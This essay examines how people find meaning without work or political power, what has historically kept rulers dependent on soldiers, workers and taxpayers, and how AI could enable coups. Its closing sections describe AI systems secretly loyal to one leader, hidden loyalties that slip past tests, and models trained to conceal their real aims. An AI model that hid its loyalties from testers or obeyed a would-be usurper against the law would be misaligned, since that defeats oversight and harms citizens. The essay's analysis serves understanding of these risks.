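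Historical leisure classes give some idea of how people live when they don't have to work. Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?* argues that there is no evidence that such people find their lives less meaningful than workers do. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives a less cheerful example from Susan Ostrander's study of upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s. Only one had a job, and they spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. Most enjoyed it, but several doubted that they achieved anything, and one said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful".

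Collier's other example, the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, is closer to a world where power is also concentrated. The courtiers were rich and had little necessary work. They had some of the best theatre in Europe, but went to it mainly to see who else was there. The duke of Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes about heraldic emblems and ceremonial hats. Collier warns against treating this as inevitable, because the court had inherited centuries of feudal custom. But it does suggest that free time and great art aren't enough if everything people want depends on the ruler's favour. A ruler who gave everyone the same unconditional income would remove some of the reasons for intrigue, but people would still want to influence the only person whose decisions counted.

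### Evidence on work, control and participation

Researchers have never observed a comfortable population that lost both its work and its political influence. They have studied people who lost one of these, or who had different amounts of control over part of their lives.

The best-known study of job loss comes from Marienthal, a small Austrian town whose only factory closed in 1930. The historian Marcus writes that 1,200 workers lost their jobs and almost three-quarters of the population came to depend on government support. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the town to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history blog, the researchers collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80, and meal records from 40 families.

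The researchers found apathy. According to a summary by the psychologist Oeser, they classed 23% of the families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken. The broken families no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances. People had more free time than ever but read few books or newspapers and planned very little. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch. *Marienthal*, the English edition of the study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes a vicious cycle in which people with fewer opportunities come to want less and then ignore the opportunities they still have.

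The Marienthal families were also poor, and their health suffered, so the study can't show how losing work affects people who keep their income. We can learn even less from it about losing political power, because the unemployed could still vote. Their interest in politics faded after they lost their work, which is a reason to fear that people without work would not defend their political influence, but it is not evidence that losing influence makes life empty.

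The Whitehall II study avoids the problem of poverty because all 10,308 participants were British civil servants with steady jobs when it began in 1985. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) compared people who had reported little control over their work in two surveys about three years apart with people who had reported a lot both times. The first group had nearly twice the odds of developing heart disease over the next few years. Later work suggests a smaller effect. *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki and colleagues, 2012) pooled data on almost 200,000 Europeans and found a 23% higher risk among people who combined high demands at work with little control.

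Some of this association may arise because people with other disadvantages end up in jobs with little control. Even if all of it is causal, heart disease is a poor measure of meaning, and deciding when to take a break is very different from deciding who governs. A ruler who monopolised politics could still let everyone organise their own day, so the Whitehall results are better evidence that people would be harmed by micromanagement than by exclusion from politics alone.

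*Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (Frey and Stutzer, 2000) comes closest to testing whether political influence itself makes people more satisfied with their lives. Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws or force a referendum. Frey and Stutzer scored these rights on a scale from 1 to 6, with cantons ranging from 1.75 in Geneva to 5.69 in Basel-Landschaft, and compared the scores with interviews of more than 6,000 residents. Each extra point went with a rise of nearly three percentage points in the share of people who reported very high satisfaction with life, after accounting for income, employment and other characteristics. Foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote, seemed to benefit less, so taking part may matter in itself, apart from any better policies that direct democracy produces.

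That result has not held up well. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and cultural differences may affect how people there answer questions about happiness. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) used newer data, accounted for language and religion, and found no robust relationship. The Swiss studies also compared only more democracy with slightly less, since even Genevans can vote in referendums. At the other extreme, the United Arab Emirates, whose citizens can't choose their rulers, came 21st in the *World Happiness Report 2025*, three places above the United States. People can be satisfied with comfortable lives under an autocracy, but neither the Swiss surveys nor the happiness ranking measured whether people find their lives meaningful.

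Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to do well. *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who had more of each reported greater well-being, even if they said they didn't especially want it. *Meaningfulness as Satisfaction of Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence* (Martela, Ryan and Steger, 2018) added the feeling of doing good for others and found that all four generally went with a stronger sense of meaning.

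These are correlations between people's own reports, and someone in a good mood may rate everything highly. The theory also defines autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own values, so a person who freely chooses to paint has autonomy under any ruler who permits painting. If the theory is right, a gentle ruler who left people alone would do much less damage to their sense of meaning than one who interfered constantly. The feeling of doing good for others looks more vulnerable, and AI that met everyone's needs would threaten it even in a democracy.

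### Meaning among people without political power

For most of history, peasants, servants and nearly all women had no say in how their countries were run, yet many found meaning in family, faith, craft and friendship. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used Gallup polls from 132 countries that asked people whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Some of the highest scores came from poor countries with authoritarian governments, such as Togo and Laos. Greater religiosity explained much of the difference between poor and rich countries. Collier similarly argues from history that people can live meaningful lives without work or self-actualisation, but not without a place in society and the respect of their peers.

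This refutes the claim that life under unchecked rulers would be meaningless. But people could still lose something, because the powerless people of the past had two things that people in an automated world might lack. First, others needed their work. A medieval peasant had no vote, but her children went hungry if she didn't bring in the harvest, so her work had a clear purpose. Second, they had some control over their own lives, because most rulers had limited reach. A king might tax a village and conscript its sons, but he could not follow what went on in every house, and villagers settled many of their own affairs.

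Family and friendship gave much less protection where the powerful could interfere in private life. Enslaved people in the American South married and raised children, but the law didn't recognise their marriages, and owners could sell husbands, wives and children separately.

Collier describes a far milder case from Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the late 1950s among working-class Italian Americans. They cared little about their jobs and spent their evenings with relatives and childhood friends, the kind of warm, close-knit life that many people hope for after work disappears. They also distrusted leaders and had few organisations of their own, so they could not effectively resist when the city decided to clear the neighbourhood for expensive apartments. They lost their homes even though they had the vote and a free press. Under rulers whom nobody could check,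 every neighbourhood would be at least as vulnerable.

Faith would probably survive best as a source of meaning. A believer can pray without being economically useful or politically influential, though many rulers have tried to control religion because it gave people a loyalty outside the rulers' control.

People who had once had influence would probably suffer more than people born later. In an experiment in the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place, and others were told in advance when to expect them. While the visits lasted, both groups did better than residents who had visitors at random times or no visitors. After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that both groups had declined sharply, while the other residents had stayed about the same. The finding is fragile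 because the study had only about 40 participants, and it concerns predictable visits as much as control over them. But it fits the common experience that losing something hurts more than never having had it.

On Taylor's view, the problem would disappear within a generation or two, as people grew up who had never expected to shape their society and didn't miss it. Wolf's view is less reassuring, because people can be mistaken about what their lives lack. In the years before the First World War, the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League collected hundreds of thousands of signatures against giving British women the vote, which few British women today would agree to give up.

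## What has kept rulers dependent on other people until now?

Rulers have always needed other people to fight their wars, collect taxes, guard prisons and grow food, and those people could desert, strike or do the job badly. In February 1917 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia ordered his troops to put down protests in the capital, Petrograd. They shot at the crowds for a day. The next morning one regiment mutinied and most of the garrison followed. Nicholas abdicated within a week.

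The Scottish philosopher David Hume had described this weakness in 1741. He argued that every government rests on opinion, because the governed are always stronger than their governors. He wrote that even a sultan who drives his subjects like animals has to lead his own guards like men. Hume's example also shows how much cruelty a ruler can get away with, because the sultan needs the guards' goodwill but not his subjects'. A guard who refuses an order alone may also die for it.

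If AI removed rulers' need for other people, the effect would depend on how much that need has restrained them and whether anything else restrains them.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, which four American political scientists developed around 2000, explains what rulers do by how many people they must keep happy. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the whole electorate, and the winning coalition is just enough voters in enough states to win. In Saudi Arabia, the selectorate is the royal family.

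Every leader has rivals. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded talk, Bueno de Mesquita explains that a leader must therefore reward the winning coalition just enough that its members wouldn't do better by defecting. The rewards can be private goods, such as cash and government contracts, or public goods, which benefit everyone. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare simplify this to a choice about how to spend a fixed budget.

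Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend. The ruler could give 100 key supporters $10 million each, but could give 10 million supporters only $100 each. Suppose also that the same money could pay for clean water worth $500 a year to every person in the country.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of clean water to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
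| 100 | $10 million | $500 | Cash |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $500 | Cash |
| 2 million | $500 | $500 | Either |
| 10 million | $100 | $500 | Clean water |

Above 2 million supporters ($1 billion ÷ $500), the water is worth more to each supporter than a share of the cash. In a country of 15 million people the water would be worth $7.5 billion, several times what it costs, but a ruler who chose it with only 100 supporters would lose them to the first rival who offered cash. A ruler with 10 million supporters would have to choose the water to keep them. This is true whatever the ruler's character, so the theory appeals to people who don't want to rely on a ruler's kindness.

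A small coalition is also cheap to keep loyal if the ruler can easily replace its members. Suppose 10,000 people could serve as one of the 100 supporters, and a rival who took power would pick among them at random. A defector would have a 1% chance of getting $10 million a year, which is worth $100,000 a year on average (leaving aside any reward for helping with the coup). The ruler can pay each supporter slightly more than that, a little over $10 million in total, and keep nearly $990 million.

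The evidence for the theory is mixed. After criticism of their statistical methods, the researchers who proposed it conceded in 2008 that some of their tests had handled other influences wrongly, but they maintained that the size of the coalition does predict how much a government provides. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory awkwardly, because both had authoritarian governments for decades after the Second World War, yet those governments spent heavily on schools and their economies grew very fast. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) tests the theory against such states.

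One plausible explanation is that both governments feared communist revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added revolutions to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A threatened ruler can appease people with more public goods, or take away the ones that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. So even people outside the winning coalition can have some influence if they could revolt or if the government's money comes from their work.

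The theory stops being useful when the ruler needs almost nobody. It still applies to a ruler with five key supporters, each of whom could demand a great deal, like the only technician who knows how to run a power station. But if the ruler needs no supporters, a rival has nobody to lure away, so the ruler has no offer to match. The theory then can't predict whether the ruler would spend the billion dollars on clean water or on palaces, because nobody else's preferences would affect the decision. Other rulers with armies of their own could still be a threat, but they would not need the population's support either.

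### When strong elites make repression worse

Kaire's *The Road to Repression* (2025) shows that a ruler's dependence on supporters, which looks like a restraint in selectorate theory, can also push the ruler into harming everyone else. About half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. Forty years ago, many economists and officials had expected dictatorships to soften once they privatised state companies, deregulated markets and opened up to trade, because people who didn't depend on the state for a job or a loan would be freer to oppose it.

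Kaire argues that liberalisation threatens the party officials and military officers around the dictator because it creates rich outsiders who may later demand a share of power. If the insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the dictator has to compensate them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. To make up for reforms that their own party's elite disliked, Mexico's presidents turned on opponents they had tolerated for years. They could not easily drop the reforms because the United States and international lenders were pressing for them.

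The earlier article *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire, 2019) found that liberalisation was associated with more repression only where the elites could credibly rebel. This supports the explanation, but governments often liberalise during economic crises, which can themselves lead to protests and crackdowns.

If Kaire is right, a ruler who didn't need strong elites would have one less reason for repression. This gives some support to the view that a completely secure ruler might be gentler than an insecure one. It also shows that the public doesn't benefit equally from every kind of dependence. Ordinary people can bargain with a ruler who needs millions of soldiers or workers, but a ruler's need for ten generals protects the generals, sometimes at the public's expense.

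Rulers can also change whom they depend on. Kaire points to China, where President Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of a new science and technology commission. The state also promotes AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Executives who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, leaving him freer to ignore the established elite. Kaire thinks it is too early to know how far this has gone.

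### Mass armies and the vote

For about a century, the great powers needed millions of ordinary men to fight for them. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute this mainly to railways. Before railways, an army of several million would have starved, because armies had to carry their food or take it from the surrounding land. The paper compares 443 country-years of war from thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime armies were on average two million men larger. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, rose by about two percentage points. France had 800,000 soldiers at the height of Napoleon's wars and more than five million in 1918.

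After 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to do some of the work of soldiers, the share of the population in the military fell back to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues are less sure that missiles caused this fall, because the great powers have fought few wars since then and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if both world wars are left out.

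Governments may have granted political rights in return for service in these armies. In the theory proposed by Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, elites can force men into uniform, but soldiers fight harder if they have a stake in the country, so elites who need them to win will give up some power.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea on countries where some men still lacked the vote. Their data cover 1,371 country-years from the early nineteenth century onwards, in which governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times. After allowing for income, urbanisation and several other factors, they estimated the chance of an extension in a given year:

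| Type of army | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| No conscripts | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Only the combination of conscription and war made a clear difference to whether governments extended the vote. The same test showed no such effect on extensions to women alone, as one would expect if governments were rewarding the people they had conscripted. Canada directly linked the vote to military service in 1917. It needed conscripts for the First World War and gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including army nurses, indigenous soldiers and men under 21, most of whom could not otherwise have voted.

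Ingesson and colleagues also report results that count against a broader version of the theory. Conscription did not make autocracies more likely to become democracies, even just after a war, when many trained men were coming home. It also did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, but its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. The Soviet Union raised some of the largest armies in history, but its soldiers had no real choice at elections.

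A rival explanation for the spread of the vote is the threat of revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would have felt. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights and weaker evidence that war did. In both explanations, though, ordinary people win rights because they could otherwise do the government serious damage.

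A theory based on soldiers is harder to reconcile with the period after 1970, when democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and then eastern Europe even as armies shrank. But governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and an economy of engineers and office workers is difficult to run by force.

### Governments that live on oil

A government with enough oil doesn't need much tax from its citizens. It can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people have less reason to demand a say and more to lose by rebelling. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer. One analysis it cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil harmed democracy. No authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

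In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed. Because oil states differ from other states in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

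*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so rulers gained little from it. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person as oil producers, the other countries became democratic five times as often.

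They also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparison. Many oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more democratic, so one can't judge oil's effect without comparing the two groups.

This reply is convincing on timing, since oil money should help a ruler only once the ruler receives it. The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if they use 1980 as the turning point, and by 4.7 points if they use 1984. They think both figures are too low, because the model assumes that oil affects democracies as much as autocracies.

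According to Ross, studies disagree about whether oil weakens existing democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. That is mildly encouraging for democracies that may one day live on AI revenue, though Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. Even in Saudi Arabia, oil has never replaced the soldiers, the police or the mostly foreign workers in private companies.

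### When people refuse to cooperate

Unarmed protesters can't defeat an army, but they can sometimes persuade it not to fight. They can also stop trains, close ports and keep civil servants at home. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to bring down a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Part of the reason is that nonviolent campaigns are larger. As Peace Magazine summarises the argument, more people will join a movement if they are less likely to die in it, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at unarmed crowds.

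In the original data, every campaign that got at least 3.5% of the population actively involved succeeded. Activists have treated that number as a target, and an organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called it "kind of a golden rule". But it is a poor guide to cause and effect, because people are more willing to join once a government is already close to falling. A huge crowd can therefore be a result of the government's weakness as well as a cause. The comparison with violent campaigns has a similar problem, since people may take up arms mainly where the government is too harsh for peaceful protest to work.

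Bahrain was an exception to the rule in 2011. Far more than 3.5% of its people protested, but the monarchy survived. It had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help, so few of the people guarding the government had relatives among the protesters.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful in general. In the Epicenter interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth put their success rate at about 50% over the previous century but only 33% in the eight years to 2017. According to Peace Magazine, only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Governments have therefore got better at surviving both kinds of campaign, though nonviolence has increased its advantage over violence.

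Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements themselves, including how they organise. Campaigns have also become smaller since the 1980s, when they typically drew around 2% of the population. Greater government brutality does not seem to be the reason for the decline, according to a summary of Chenoweth's research in Peace Science Digest. Since 1955 governments have carried out mass killings in 23% of nonviolent campaigns, compared with 68% of violent ones.

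A third of these campaigns still succeed, which is a lot given that they face governments with all the weapons. But their success rate fell while every government still relied on human soldiers and police, so the ability of these forces to refuse orders doesn't guarantee that protest will work.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021) combines these arguments. He points out that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends that have lasted only a couple of centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few centuries and then died out. European witch-hunting took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

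Garfinkel then draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. In a farming society the rich own land, which a democratic government can easily divide among the poor, so landowners have good reason to resist democracy. Industrialists have less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that train their workers. As a country industrializes, refusing reform also becomes more dangerous for elites, because workers live close together in cities, can stop production and may have served in a mass army.

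Automation would reverse much of this. A strike is no threat if the machines keep working, and elites with automated police would have less to fear from crowds. They would also have more to lose from elections, since most people might live on welfare payments and vote to take a larger share of the owners' income. Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialisation and full automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. Assuming that people and states still exist in a thousand years, he estimated a roughly four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies then than now.

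That number is hard to defend. Nobody has counted how many two-century trends reversed and how many lasted, and Garfinkel notes that Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer. He also acknowledges that the economic theory has gaps. It largely leaves out culture and fits some countries badly.

In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), the political scientist David Stasavage disputes the idea that democracy is recent. He says that government by consent arose independently in many different societies, such as the Huron of North America, and looks rare mainly if one counts only large, well-organised states. But his explanation supports the rest of Garfinkel's argument. A summary of his book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* explains that rulers with capable bureaucracies, or with dense populations they could easily reach, could impose autocracy.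 Those without such advantages had to consult local leaders to collect taxes. On this account, early rulers shared power because they couldn't govern without other people's help, and some stopped sharing it when they no longer needed that help.

Evidence from modern democracies is more reassuring. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) draws on cases from 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies whose standards slipped survived more often than they broke down. High incomes helped, as did competition between parties, even in poor countries. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Treisman estimated that the United States had a far lower risk of breakdown than any democracy that has failed, though he wrote before V-Dem stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy. Both studies suggest that wealth protects democracy, and Treisman found little evidence that weakening norms among politicians had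 caused past failures. The protection might not survive automation if it depends on rich economies needing educated, willing workers, but it might if wealth works in some other way, for instance by leaving people with little reason to back extremists.

Technology has also sometimes helped rulers and sometimes helped the people they ruled. George Orwell argued in 1945 that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets and rifles help ordinary people, while expensive ones such as tanks and bombers help despots. The printing press let Martin Luther's followers spread his writings faster than the Church could suppress them. In the 1970s Iranians copied Ayatollah Khomeini's sermons onto cassettes, which helped bring down the Shah, though the government that followed was not a democracy. Railways gave conscripts more bargaining power, but they also carried officials and troops to villages that had once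 been left to run themselves.

Some advances in rights had little to do with rulers needing support. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a petition campaign, when it faced neither war nor revolution. Rulers can hold democratic values, and institutions can help put those values into practice. A written constitution also helps people coordinate resistance. A soldier who refuses an order alone risks punishment, but if everyone knows the order is illegal, each soldier has more reason to expect that others will refuse too.

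In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed over the fence to get in, and all 190 who were present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The court said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

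## How could AI help a small group seize a government?

The soldiers Yoon sent to the National Assembly had to decide how hard to try to carry out their orders without knowing what the rest of the army would do. Soldiers face the same problem in most coups. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize a government illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters, so the group would have fewer soldiers to win over, and perhaps none.

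### Why coups are hard

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers he interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They picked the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and concern for their soldiers.

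A made-up example shows how this can lead an officer to join a coup he dislikes. Suppose he scores outcomes by how bad they would be for him, giving 10 to ending up on the losing side and 2 to the guilt of betraying the government. If he thinks the coup has a 70% chance of success, staying loyal has an expected score of 7 (70% × 10). Joining has an expected score of 5 (30% × 10, plus 2), so he joins. He would join at any chance of success above 60%. An officer who gave the guilt an 8 would join only if he put the chance above 90%, and one who gave it more than 10 would never join.

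Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain while it is still in doubt. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They might seize the main radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Every hour without an objection makes the claim more believable. A minority of the army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because nobody can safely ask the others what they think.

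The same uncertainty can ruin a coup that has powerful support. In August 1991, hardliners backed by the Soviet Union's top officers tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin stood on a tank and denounced them, some units changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz thinks Singh overstates the importance of messages. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that rebel soldiers in Turkey took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the news until middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them. Those officers were like the one in the example whose conscience would never let him join. On either view, a coup's success depends on what other soldiers are willing to do.

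Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% of those in Latin America and 50% of those in Asia had at least one coup attempt, according to Singh's figures in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Established democracies have had very few. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too, so a general who ordered a coup would probably find himself alone.

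### Sudden coups and slow ones

Hugo Chávez tried to take power in Venezuela in two ways. In 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed military coup. He then won the 1998 presidential election and weakened the checks on his office over many years. In 2004, for example, his supporters in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies. By 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian.

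Davidson calls the slow method an executive coup. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves powers into his own office, often by legal means. Democracy may not end on any single day, so soldiers and citizens may never get an obvious signal to resist. But the leader's opponents have years to fight back. In 2002, for example, Venezuelan officers held Chávez prisoner for two days before loyal troops restored him.

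A leader who takes power gradually needs many helpers, including judges, legislators and officials, and has to give them a cause they can defend in public. AI could do the work of officials who refused to cooperate, and it could help the leader outmanoeuvre opponents. In a sudden coup, AI would mainly replace soldiers. A leader can also combine both methods, first weakening the courts and then using force against the people who still object.

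Davidson thinks AI most obviously increases the risk of executive coups. Rich democracies have been good at preventing military coups but less good at stopping elected leaders from removing checks on their power, as happened in Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

### What AI could change

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors. They focus mainly on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They call an AI system loyal to someone if it serves that person's interests even when doing so breaks the law.

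| Risk factor | People whose refusal would no longer matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce openly loyal to one leader | Soldiers, police and civil servants who reject unlawful orders | AI can do their jobs, the leader decides whom it obeys, and the remaining people can't or don't resist |
| Hidden loyalties | Officials, engineers and inspectors who would block a disloyal system if they recognised it | Tests miss the loyalty, and it reaches systems that control weapons or government |
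| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Experts who would refuse to help plan a coup, or would report it | The plotters have a large lead, their AI is very good at the relevant skills, and few people can see how they use it |

An openly loyal workforce is the simplest of the three. A military robot has no conscience, and the leader doesn't have to convince it that the coup will succeed. Davidson suggests that replacing 10% of a force with robots could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. If Singh is right, the robots would also make human soldiers more likely to give in, because everyone could see that at least part of the army was certain to obey.

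The leader could ask for such an army openly, and the plan would not require AI that is brilliant at strategy. Davidson imagines a period of high tension between the United States and China, in which the president says that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief. Drones have never checked whether an order is lawful, so this would seem normal. Davidson thinks it would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since the framers did not foresee robot armies. Once the machines were in service, the president could ignore court rulings a little more each year and send robots to clear away protesters. He would probably use as little force as possible, because he would still want people to see his rule as legitimate.

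Replacing civil servants with loyal AI would remove another check on a leader. Officials can leak a plan, delay it or refuse to sign it, and a leader who wants to spy on opponents needs many of them to cooperate. Davidson mentions Ghana, where military rulers became so unpopular that they returned the country to more democratic government, because they couldn't run it without the rest of society. With enough capable AI, rulers in the same position might be able to stay in power.

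Hidden loyalties would matter most to people who lack the authority to demand obedience openly. Researchers have shown in small-scale demonstrations that they can train a model to conceal its real aims. Getting a hidden loyalty into an actual army would be much harder, because a modern military has hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and contractors and government testers examine many of them. A new test might also expose the plot years later. Davidson doesn't know whether these obstacles can be overcome. They would be smaller if AI did nearly all the work of building new AI and few people checked the results.

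Exclusive access to capable AI would give plotters the equivalent of a large expert staff whose members never resign or talk to journalists. It would also leave their opponents with worse advice. Davidson is unsure this would be enough by itself, and thinks plotters would mostly use it to plan how to get loyal systems into the army and government. Very advanced AI might instead design new weapons and have automated factories build them outside the regular forces, but this is far more speculative. Davidson also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

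### Presidents, generals and company leaders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three groups who could stage such a coup. They start with very different advantages.

| Actor | What they already control | What they lack | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Legal command of the armed forces, many appointments, public authority | The strongest AI systems, where private companies own them | Courts, legislators, voters, officers, AI suppliers |
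| Military officials | Troops, weapons and some purchasing decisions | Public authority and control of the civilian government | Other commanders, the head of state, the people who keep the country running |
| Leaders of AI companies | The strongest models, often before anyone else can use them | Legal authority and weapons | Their own staff, regulators, military testers, rival suppliers |

A head of state's main advantage is that he can act in public. A president who openly demands AI systems loyal to him and is refused can try again later. A company leader who tried to make an AI secretly loyal to himself would be committing a serious crime, and its discovery would probably end his career and his company. But the company leader already has the best AI, whereas a president would have to take control of it or persuade the company to cooperate.

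Davidson considers already authoritarian countries, such as China and Russia, especially vulnerable because their leaders have removed most of the checks on their power. AI could end those leaders' dependence on party officials and generals.

Automation could weaken generals as well as strengthen them. A general's influence comes partly from the soldiers who follow him, and he would lose much of it if machines that took orders only from the president replaced those soldiers. The officials who buy military AI and set its rules could become more important than those who command it in the field. An automated army might therefore make a coup by generals harder and a coup by the president easier.

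Companies have rarely overthrown governments. In 1911 the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray paid for an armed expedition that helped bring down the government of Honduras, but he had to hire men to do the fighting. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take power. Fighter planes need pilots, and the state trains them. A modern army also buys from many suppliers, who would all have to conspire. An AI company might someday supply both the weapon and the system that operates it. If only one or two companies had the best AI, fewer suppliers would have to conspire.

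### Armed forces and AI in 2026

Every large army still needs soldiers. Machines have quickly taken over some of the fighting in Ukraine, where drones now cause a large share of the deaths. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. But people operated those machines remotely, and others built, repaired and carried them. A general who wanted to use such machines in a coup would still need the operators to agree.

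In early 2026 the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help select sites to bomb in Iran, and was still using it a week after the government had banned it. The ban came after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. As Andrew Hall recounts in *The Dictatorship Eval*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon instead, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order.

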